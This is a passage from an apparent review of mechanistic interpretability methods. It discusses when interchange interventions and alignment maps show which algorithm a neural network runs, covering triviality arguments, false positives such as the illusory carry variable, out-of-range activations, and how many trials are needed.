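The case for calling M and M* one algorithm is that M correctly describes the effects of intervening on M*. For any question of the form "what if the left pair had matched?", a specific operation on M* produces the answer M predicts. We can also change B₁ without disturbing B₂, and the order in which we change them doesn't matter. If explaining a system means being able to predict and control it, M seems to explain M*. Anderson's mimicry argument relied on the same kind of invertible translation between rival models.

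On the other hand, M* has no part that represents whether the right pair matches, and it never uses D₁, its only record of the left pair. Deleting D₁ would leave every answer right, while deleting B₁ would break M. D₁ is like the neuron that held x + y but had an outgoing weight of zero, which a swap was supposed to expose. With this map, the swap instead reads the unused value and writes the answer the circuit would have given if it had used it.

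I would put more weight on the second argument if the question is which computation the circuit carries out when nobody interferes with it.

Geiger and colleagues take a position between the two. They accept that M* implements M in a minimal sense, but add that such an implementation may explain very little, and that we might not want to explain an agent's success by M if the agent had really found M*. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions doesn't establish where the detailed model represents each variable.

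### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers had already met this problem when debating what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. As Shagrir recounts in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, John Searle similarly claimed in 1992 that a wall was implementing the word processor WordStar. If they were right, saying that a brain runs a particular program would mean nothing, because a rock would run it too.

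Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through Putnam's argument using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can divide the seven minutes into seven distinct stages. We then define "a" as being in stage 1, 3, 5 or 7, and "b" as being in stage 2, 4 or 6. The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton.

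Chalmers replied that this matches only a single run. To implement an automaton, an object must also make the correct transitions in situations that never arise. If the rock had been in state "a" under slightly different conditions, it would still have had to move to "b". And if the automaton has states C and D that this run never visits, the rock must have states that correspond to them and follow the same transition rules.

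Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, even under the stricter definition. A clock reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial stays wherever someone sets it. A mark on a rock can serve as a dial. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's states to one run of the automaton. With the dial at 2, we match them to a run that starts from a state the first run missed, and we continue this way until we have covered every state.

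According to Geiger and colleagues, Chalmers eventually answered by using automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejected the appeal to what would have happened. He defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the sequence of states an automaton passes through as it runs a program. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), others have argued that an object can match even the full set of hypothetical transitions if we may define its states however we like.

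Swap tests already include most of what Chalmers asked for, because they check what would happen under changed conditions and require each variable to have a separate part of the mapped layer. Geiger and colleagues therefore see the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. Both proofs assume that states never repeat, which lets us attach any label to each state. Putnam assumes that a rock is never in the same state twice, and Sutter and colleagues assume that a network never gives two inputs the same activations.

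Unlike the rock, the network has to solve the task, so Geiger and colleagues suggest a positive reading of the theorem. Some theorems show that any agent that behaves well enough must contain a model of its environment, and this one could similarly show that any network that solves a task can be controlled through any algorithm for it. But the map used for this control already has the algorithm's predictions built into it, so it is hard to see what we would learn about the network.

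They also point out that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps hard to learn, even with RevNets. This was true of the first-object candidate, but for the equalities and the name patterns, RevNets learned good maps for untrained networks. Difficulty alone therefore won't stop untrained networks from passing the test.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most common way to avoid the theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. No rotation aligns M with M*, which matches intuition. True is written as 1 and false as −1, and the sign of D₂ determines the answer. Changing the left pair from "different" to "same" should turn the answer from false to true when the right pair matches, and from true to false when it doesn't. In M*, a linear map would have to make both changes by adding the same amount to D₂, which is impossible.

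A rotation also can't compare two objects by itself, so a high score is more likely to reflect the network's own computation. In Pythia, rotations scored well only once the model had learned the task, which supports this.

The objection is that networks may not store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, reading one symbol at a time. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the magnitude along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no linear swap can replace just one. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, but most searches have used linear methods, which could have missed one.

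Linear maps can also produce false positives, as *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, and a later section covers these. The paper still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, along with harder tests.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) looks for a principled middle ground, though for probes rather than alignment maps. It proposes that the set of permitted probes shouldn't change when we stretch, rotate or shift a layer's coordinates, since these changes leave the layer's structure intact. Linear and quadratic probes both satisfy this rule, the latter because a quadratic function stays quadratic after these changes. The rule might not be strict enough for alignment maps, because with true as 1 and false as −1, translating from M* to M only requires multiplying D₁ by D₂, which is quadratic.

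### Preferring simple maps

We could penalize nonlinear maps for their complexity instead of banning them. The maps in the proof are lookup tables with an entry for every possible swap, so almost any penalty would exclude them. In the Pythia experiment, the map complexity needed for a perfect score fell as the model learned, which suggests this complexity measures something about the model.

It is hard to decide how much complexity a given gain in IIA justifies. Researchers who used probes disagreed over the same question, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network hasn't. They proposed testing whether the probe could memorize random labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring the length of the shortest description of the probe and its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, these researchers never settled the question. In the task with three pairs, one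 candidate algorithm did better with rotations and the other with narrow RevNets, so which one ranks higher might depend on how complexity is penalized.

### Requiring maps to generalize

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalization. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs, or after further training, rather than explain answers it has already given. A map that works only on the inputs used to find it doesn't help with that.

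Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. If the child uses M, replacing the faces with arrows should cause little trouble. Once the child can tell whether two arrows point the same way, the final comparison works as before. Geiger and colleagues don't spell this out, but a child who used M* would have to learn a new way of computing the whole answer. The two circuits give the same answers on all 16 original inputs, but we would expect different things from a child using one or the other when the task changes.

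There is some evidence that this works in language models. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would correctly answer altered versions of a task, such as the price-range question with the price in Turkish lira.

The main weakness of this limit is that someone has to choose which inputs count as new. The maps for untrained Pythia models kept working on new sentences with familiar names and failed only when the names were new. The map for the untrained equality network kept working even on new random objects. Generalization is still the most useful of these limits in practice, because it can detect a bad map without any assumption about how networks store information. It works best with an untrained network as a control and the same family of maps for every candidate.

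### Requiring the parts to represent something

The last proposal is to accept a map only if the parts it picks out represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. Geiger and colleagues require that a part carries information about the property it represents, that the system uses that information for the task, and that the part can be wrong. In M, B₂ meets all three conditions. If we force it to 0 when the right pair matches, it misrepresents the pair, which makes the answer wrong.

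This could rule out M* as an implementation of M, because D₁ carries information about the left pair that the circuit never uses. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the operations in the translation, rather than the values of D₁ and D₂, could represent the left pair. But under this more lenient reading the condition excludes little, because the theorem guarantees suitable operations for any algorithm.

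There is also a risk of circularity. On many accounts, what a part represents depends on its role in the computation, so we'd need to know the algorithm first. Mistakes raise a similar problem. Suppose a network behaves like M except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network better than M does. We can call the exception a mistake only if we already prefer M, perhaps because it is simpler. It is also hard to insist on "natural" parts instead. Chalmers considered this reply to Putnam and set it aside because there seemed to be no objective line between natural and unnatural states.

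A stricter rule in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* does not refer to representation. It requires individual mechanisms to match, as well as the results of interventions, so each step of the algorithm must correspond to some arrangement of the network's components. M* as it stands has no component that compares the right pair by itself, and none that compares the results of two comparisons. The paper leaves open how often typical examples of causal abstraction would meet this standard.

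## The carry in two-digit addition and other false positives

Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup tables that let an unrestricted map fit any algorithm to any network, but some false positives remain. A linear map can combine two directions in a layer even if the network never uses them together. A swap along the combined direction then gives the output the algorithm predicts, but through a computation the network doesn't normally perform.

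### An unused direction and a dormant one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a very small example. Their network copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first neuron varies with the input but has no outgoing weight, so it is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant. It stays at zero on every input, but setting it to another value would change the output. Only the third carries x to the output.

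If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden layer holds (1, 0, 1) on the base and (5, 0, 5) on the source. Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), and the network outputs 5. Another swap is along the diagonal between the first two neurons, the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise equally. The source's h₁ is higher by 4, and this swap adds half of that difference to each of h₁ and h₂. The hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

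The diagonal passes this test for every pair of numbers, though the swap doesn't change h₃. Yet swapping h₁ and h₂ together gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. A swap along the other diagonal, where h₂ falls as h₁ rises, lowers the output by 4, and on normal inputs this always cancels the large effect of the first diagonal. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a layer add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

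### The name task in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, the task of naming who receives something. Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and heads in later layers that use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute almost nothing. It has 3,072 neurons and outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer don't affect its output.

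They used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
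| the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Every part of the residual stream is connected to something downstream, so for the residual direction, that column shows the effect after removing the part that the three most important later heads ignore. The residual direction keeps nearly all its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of it. Swapping the whole MLP even makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name.

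Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the MLP helps with the task.

A similar effect occurs with facts. In GPT-2 XL, a one-dimensional swap in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but without the disconnected part, the swap no longer did this. This may explain why editing a fact in a language model can succeed in layers that don't appear to store it.

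### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the three-neuron network, h₃ carries the input, so (0, 0, 1) is a good direction. Removing the part of it that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, swapping 5 into 1 along this remainder gives 1.8, so only 20% of the effect survives.

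That figure comes from leaving the remainder at its shortened length. A swap normally uses a direction of length 1, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 again. Rescaling also gives 5 for the diagonal, because the output depends on the hidden layer only through the direction (0, 2, 1), and both remainders point along it. So the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. The test gets more information in GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one.

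Their broader point doesn't depend on the calculation. Activations vary in whatever directions the earlier layers produce, including some that later layers ignore. In the small network, every change in the input moves h₁ as much as h₃. So we shouldn't expect a faithful representation to avoid ignored directions entirely.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. The MLP direction had an IIA of only 4.2%, which they count as finding nothing. The preference score can be high even when no answer changes. If a swap lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%, but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this is still a large effect for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

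In the experiment on facts, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was scored on that same pair, so it only had to find some way of making the model return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues doubt that such directions would work for other facts.

The two groups agree about most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Geiger also co-wrote the later conference version of the paper that the reply criticizes. The groups disagree about what a successful swap in the MLP would mean.

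We can't settle this with the small network because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, if we rotate its hidden layer, the diagonal takes over the role of h₃, and the other two directions become a disconnected and dormant pair. Their case about GPT-2 therefore assumes that an MLP is a meaningful unit, separate from the attention heads. If we grant that, the result for the whole MLP is better evidence than the argument about ignored directions. The MLP's total contribution to the difference between the two prompts is close to zero. It might contain two strong signals that cancel, but it would be surprising if this happened in every MLP where such a direction exists.

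### Tying a subject's gender to the verb's number

*Parasite Features*, a later paper, shows that the false positive can occur even when the network uses both directions, as long as it uses them for unrelated purposes. All that is required is one direction that separates two kinds of input and another that changes the output.

The paper's example is a made-up grammar rule that no competent English model follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs, and feminine subjects take plural ones. The rule gives "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are".

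Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on the verb. The second, n, makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). Now use the linear alignment map

$$u = g, \qquad v = n - g$$

and treat u as the variable that sets the verb. With "the man" as the base, u = −1 and v = 0. Swapping in u = 1 from "the woman" and leaving v alone gives (1, 0). To convert back, we set g = u = 1 and n = v + u = 1, so the verb becomes plural, just as the made-up rule predicts.

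The connection between gender and number comes from the map, not the network, because if n − g stays fixed while g rises by 2, n must also rise by 2. Swapping the whole layer would have given (1, −1), and the verb would have stayed singular.

A rotation is less flexible because it takes the source's value and changes the base along the same direction. When the two directions are perpendicular, at most half of the difference in gender can go into number. In this example, the best rotation moves n from −1 to 0, which is on the boundary. But if gender were −3 or 3 instead of −1 or 1, half the difference would be 3, and a rotation would make the verb plural too.

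### When such a map exists

The paper's theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map makes the algorithm a perfect match for the network:

1. One direction separates the two kinds of input, with a clear gap between them.
2. Moving far enough along a different direction reliably changes the output from one answer to the other.
3. Inputs of the same kind lie close together along the separating direction, compared with their distance from the point where the output changes. Otherwise, a map strong enough to change the answer between the two kinds could also change it within one kind.

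The proof also assumes that the network gives the algorithm's answers on normal runs. The conditions don't depend on whether the network itself connects the two directions. A second theorem covers rotations, which need a wider gap between the kinds of input because they can't amplify the difference.

The made-up rule can't score perfectly, because a normal model writes "is" after both subjects. Many different verbs can also follow either subject, so no single continuation is correct. The researchers therefore measured how far each swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. They used a map slightly richer than a rotation. It rotates the whole layer, then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, this map had a strong effect and did better than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, it multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 17 at the best layer, compared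 with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so plain rotations may also find such features.

The researchers also made a sentence's topic control its sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping from a sentence about an impressive breakfast into one about an impressive concert should make the model more likely to label the second sentence negative. With nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training data, swaps between topics made the target label 37 times more likely relative to the other, on average.

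### The carry variable

A false positive does more damage when the algorithm is plausible than when it is one nobody would propose, such as gender setting the number of a verb. For example, the MIB benchmark proposes that a language model might add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and keeping a separate variable for whether to carry a one.

In the base, 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so there is a carry, and the answer is 91. In the source, 18 + 11, the ones digits add up to 9, so there is no carry, and the answer is 29. If we replace only the base's carry with the source's, the base keeps its own digits but loses the extra ten, and the algorithm predicts 81. This differs from both original answers, so a model can't pass the test by repeating either one.

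Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but rotations failed to find a carry variable in it. The slightly richer map found one, with its strongest effect at layer 20. Someone who looked only at the swaps could conclude that the model stores a carry in a form that rotations are too simple to isolate.

The researchers then trained the same kind of map on targets in which the carry changed the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. If that number is 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 88. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet the swaps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every target. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a carry. It shows only that the layer contains one direction that distinguishes sums with a carry from those without, and another that changes the answer by 10.

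The location also gives some reason for doubt. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model combines the numbers in short sums at layer 18, so by layer 20 it may already have computed the total. Information about the carry could remain there after the model has used it, or it could be a by-product of a method that doesn't carry. The model could still have a real carry variable in an earlier layer, or one that no linear map can isolate.

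### Plotting the plane

The richer part of the map acts on only two coordinates, so the researchers could plot what it had learned. They took a random test prompt, moved its activation to a point in the plane of those two coordinates, and recorded how the answer changed. They repeated this across the plane to plot the model's responses, then marked where normal prompts lie.

For the carry, all the normal prompts lay in a region where the answer didn't change. Sums with and without a carry were at different places along one diagonal, and the regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 were at opposite ends of the other. So one direction separates the inputs and a different one changes the output, and the swap works only because the map links them. The plot for gender and verb number looked the same.

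By contrast, when the researchers trained the map on a genuine variable, grammatical number in ordinary subject-verb agreement ("the key is", "the keys are"), singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. Moving from one group to the other also changes the output.

The carry plot also fits a direction that adds 10 to any total. A real carry is either 0 or 1, so setting it to 1 in a sum that already has a carry should change nothing.

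### Removing the subspace

If Llama used this plane to add, removing it should cause mistakes. The researchers set the activation's two coordinates in the plane to zero and let the model continue. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. Removing random planes from the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than for a typical random plane, so the model may use this plane a little, but it doesn't need the plane to add.

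A small drop doesn't prove that a part is unused, though. When part of a language model is damaged, later components that normally contribute little sometimes take over. If Llama has such a backup, it could rely on the plane in normal runs and still add correctly without it. The removal test is more convincing alongside the absurd targets and the plot, which don't have this weakness.

How much we remove also matters. In the three-neuron network, setting h₁ and h₂ to zero leaves the output for x = 1 at 1, so the network doesn't need either. But if we remove only the diagonal between them, the hidden layer becomes (0.5, −0.5, 1) and the output falls to 0. We would wrongly conclude that the network relies on the diagonal, when we have only stopped two effects from canceling. Removing the whole plane, as the researchers did for the carry, avoids this mistake.

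No removal test is possible for the made-up rule of grammar, since the model doesn't follow it in the first place.

### Activations outside the normal range

A swap combines values from two runs, so it can create a state that no single input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is almost unavoidable. If normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The same happens for nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured shifts away from normal activations in three common methods, including the Boundless DAS experiment on price ranges.

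A swap can produce activations outside the normal range without being misleading. In the three-neuron network, normal activations always have the form (x, 0, x). Swapping h₃ produces (1, 0, 5), which never occurs normally, but the mismatch is in a neuron that doesn't affect the output. Swapping along the diagonal produces (3, 2, 1), which activates the normally dormant second neuron. Grant and colleagues call the first kind of shift harmless and the second pernicious.

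One of their examples shows how a pernicious shift can look like success. A small network recognizes class A when any of three neurons is active, but class-A inputs only ever activate the first or the second. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to a class-B activation made the network answer "A", as intended, but only because it activated the third neuron, which no normal input does. The result is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognizes A.

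A shift can also do damage that a particular test doesn't show. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activation produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including some where C would not normally appear.

An intervention that changes the output through a route normal inputs never use is a false positive if the claim is about which algorithm the network normally runs. It may still be good enough for someone who only wants to control the output, provided that it works in every context where they plan to use it.

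As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map to keep swapped activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they average the activations from normal inputs that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalize distance from that average. In the price-range experiment, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the normal range without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, maps trained this way also transferred better to classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller shifts reduce the risk of hidden routes but don't rule them out.

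### Looking for hidden routes downstream

Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can identify the misleading swaps. They planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every normal test prompt, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off and repeat a successful swap to see whether it had depended on them.

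At the place of the swap, distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a successful swap had worked through a planted pathway. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is guessing, neither of two common distance measures scored above 0.62 on any task. On a task about predicting "he" or "she", they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful swaps.

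Checking later layers worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within the range it has on normal runs with the same output, then measured how much of the swap's effect disappeared. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions of the check helped in only some of these cases.

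DAS is especially likely to find hidden pathways because it searches for whatever produces the target output. When planted pathways used out-of-range neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement depended on unusual later activity when the researchers kept DAS away from the layer's main directions. The experiments with planted pathways therefore show that DAS can exploit hidden pathways, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary models.

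This check can also miss a feature like the one in the carry case. In the gender example, the swap turns "the man" into (1, 1), the same state that "the women" would produce. The values and the network's later computation are all normal, and only the route from the source's gender to the base's verb is false.

### Which checks catch which error

Testing on new inputs exposed maps that had memorized names, but it doesn't catch most of these errors. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names and sentence templates, and the carry map succeeded on sums held out from its training. Both results rely on directions that exist throughout the trained model, so they hold when the inputs change.

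| Error | Checks that can expose it | Checks it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| a disconnected direction joined to a dormant one | removing the disconnected part, swapping the whole component, randomizing the component's weights | new inputs |
| two working but unrelated directions tied together | absurd targets, plotting the plane, removing the plane | new inputs, normal ranges |
| a hidden pathway that pushes neurons out of range | limiting later neurons to their normal range | distance at the swap |
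| a hidden pathway that keeps every neuron in range | none reliably | distance at the swap, limits on single neurons |
| a real effect that training has exaggerated | comparison with a swap of the whole state | IIA |

In the last row, for GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), although it seems to be faithful. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this kind of excess to training that keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

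A comparison with the whole state also exposes the gender rule, since replacing everything about "the man" with "the woman" leaves the verb singular. It helps little with the carry, because replacing the whole state with that of 18 + 11 should give 29 whether or not the model can lose a carry and keep its other digits. For variables like this, training the same map on absurd targets is the most direct control, and it requires no assumption about which parts of the network are natural units.

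## Equally accurate networks and the number of swaps needed

The AND network has only 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so a researcher can try them all and get an exact IIA. A language model has too many pairs of prompts to try, so researchers have to measure IIA on a sample, and the result may differ noticeably from the true value. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many trials it takes to establish a claim about what goes on inside a network. They also find that equally accurate networks can differ in how many of their parts carry the same information.

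### How much one trial tells us

A trial is one run of the network with some intervention and a recorded outcome. Suppose the true mechanism is θ and a rival mechanism is θ′. If they give the outcomes different probabilities, each trial provides some evidence for one over the other. The usual measure of this evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\theta'}) = \sum_y P_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{P_\theta(y)}{P_{\theta'}(y)}$$

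For each outcome y, the logarithm compares the probability of y under the true mechanism with its probability under the rival. The sum averages this comparison over the outcomes the true mechanism produces. The sum is zero when the two mechanisms give every outcome the same probability.

Many different mechanisms could make a claim false, and the hardest to rule out is the one whose outcomes look most like the true ones. The researcher can also choose which experiments to run. The central quantity in the paper therefore takes the nearest falsifying mechanism and the best mix of experiments:

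$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta'\,:\,\text{claim false}}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'})$$

Here a stands for a type of experiment and w_a for the share of trials spent on it. Suppose a procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most α. He and colleagues prove that if the procedure is certain to accept the claim when it is true, it needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. If D* is zero, the procedure accepts even a true claim with probability at most α, however many trials it runs.

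Suppose a paper claims that swapping a certain group of neurons gives the predicted output more than 90% of the time. Of the mechanisms that would make this claim false, the closest to meeting it has a success rate of exactly 90%. The table gives the minimum number of swaps for α = 0.05.

| True success rate | D* per swap | Minimum average number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.051 | 58 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 180 |
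| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 90.5% | 0.00014 | 21,000 |

Close to the threshold, halving the gap makes the claim about four times as expensive to establish.

### Two systems that no input-output test can separate

He and colleagues give an example where D* is exactly zero, using two systems of four noisy on-off units: a recurrent network and a chain. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on, but it gets this wrong 15% to 22% of the time. In the chain, the first unit is random, and each later unit copies the one before it with about 70% reliability.

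The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. The input passes through two copying steps in the chain and through all three other units in the recurrent network. Those three units' starting states don't affect the output, because each one reaches it by two routes, and adding the same value twice doesn't change whether a total is odd. With noise, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time in both systems, whatever the starting state.

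Every input-output trial of this kind therefore has a divergence of zero, so no number of them can establish a claim that is true of one system and false of the other. The paper's claim is that the recurrent network is "integrated", a property that one theory equates with consciousness. By that theory's measure, the network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero.

Recording a single unit halfway through is enough to tell the recurrent network from the chain. Suppose units 1 and 3 start on and units 2 and 4 start off. After one update, unit 2 of the recurrent network is off 80% of the time, because two of its inputs are on. In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1, so it is on about 70% of the time. Even with a sensor that is wrong on a tenth of the trials, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds in about four trials.

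Those odds apply only to this chain, and ruling out every mechanism that would falsify the claim could take much longer. The behavior also matches only at a delay of two updates, and the outputs differ after one or three. But He and colleagues prove that, for any delay we choose, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart that behaves the same at that delay.

### Different numbers of units and heads

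They then used swaps to study 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, which they had trained to read six bits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, the parity so far.

Suppose the base is 110010 and the source begins with 100. After the network reads the first three bits of the base, the researchers replace the values of some hidden units with those from the source, then let the network read the rest of the base. The base has three 1s, so its answer is "odd". If the swapped units carry the parity, the answer should become "even", because the source's first three bits contain one 1 and the base's last three add another.

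They tried every group of hidden units on all 512 combinations of bits, so these scores have no sampling error. For each network, they looked for the smallest group that succeeded more than 90% of the time. A group can pass this threshold while failing nearly a fifth of the swaps that should change the answer, because half the time the base and source have the same parity and the answer shouldn't change.

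The language model experiments used the indirect object identification task and swapped attention heads at the last token. The source input was the same sentence with the other name repeated.

| Networks | Accuracy | Size of the smallest sufficient group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 parity networks | 100% | 2 units in ten, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small | about 99% | 3 heads |
| five retrained models with the same architecture | about 99% | 2 heads in each |
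| ten training runs of Pythia-160M | 91–99% | 1 head in two, 2 in four, 3 in three, 5 in one |

The ten Pythia runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In one run, a single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while the best single head in another run did so on only 23.6%. The smallest group that the search found for that second run had five heads, though a group of three or four might also work.

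The numbers also change during training. In one Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward, while the figure for the best single head fell from 93% to 29%.

### A different circuit or a different algorithm?

Méloux and colleagues divide a mechanistic explanation into what the algorithm is and where in the network it runs. The number of units or heads belongs to the second part. In all 30 parity networks, the sufficient group passed a test for the same variable, so at this level of detail the networks seem to run the same algorithm with different layouts.

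One network might store the parity in one unit, while another stores two copies and adds them. Swapping one copy in the second network leaves the other in place, so the smallest sufficient group has two units, even though both networks use the same variable in the same way.

Groups of the same size can also implement different algorithms. Suppose one network tracks only the parity, while another counts the 1s and checks at each step whether the count is odd. Swapping in the source's count also brings in its parity, so both networks pass every swap of the whole group. To tell them apart, we'd have to swap part of the group, as Geiger and colleagues did when they found that BERT's apparent representation of an entailment relation contained representations of two words.

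Part of the variation comes from the threshold. In one of the retrained models, He and colleagues found that the best pair of heads scored 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% at five points late in training. With a threshold of 95%, the smallest sufficient group therefore has 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2 heads at those points. It would be strange to conclude that the model changed its algorithm twice.

The models that tracked shuffled objects are a better example of different algorithms, because the two groups responded differently to the same swaps and made different errors. A difference in the number of heads doesn't imply either of these differences.

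### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva try to answer the question more directly, by testing whether two networks share an algorithm that nobody has identified. Their principle is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They apply it as follows:

1. Make a variant of each network by altering components that don't affect its answers. The variant should still run the same algorithm.
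2. Measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether the first network is closer to its own variant than to the second network, then do the same starting from the second.
4. Repeat this n times, and let s be the number of the 2n comparisons in which a network was closer to its own variant.

The score, which they call congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

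If the two networks are interchangeable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0.

The method separated sorting from counting in networks built to run known algorithms. Sun and Toneva also applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models doing indirect object identification. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They conclude that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M are equivalent on this task, so interpreting the smaller one would be enough. Earlier research had also found that larger Pythia models use more components for the task without changing the algorithm.

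But the GPT-2 and Pythia comparison can't fully distinguish a different algorithm from a different circuit. The evidence that the two families differ comes from earlier studies of their circuits, and the score measures similarity between activations. Two networks could run the same algorithm and still get a low score if no linear map relates the ways they store its variables. The method also requires knowing which components don't matter, and in this experiment that information came from circuits that other researchers had already found. Researchers can use the method without naming the algorithm, but they still have to do much of the work of locating it.

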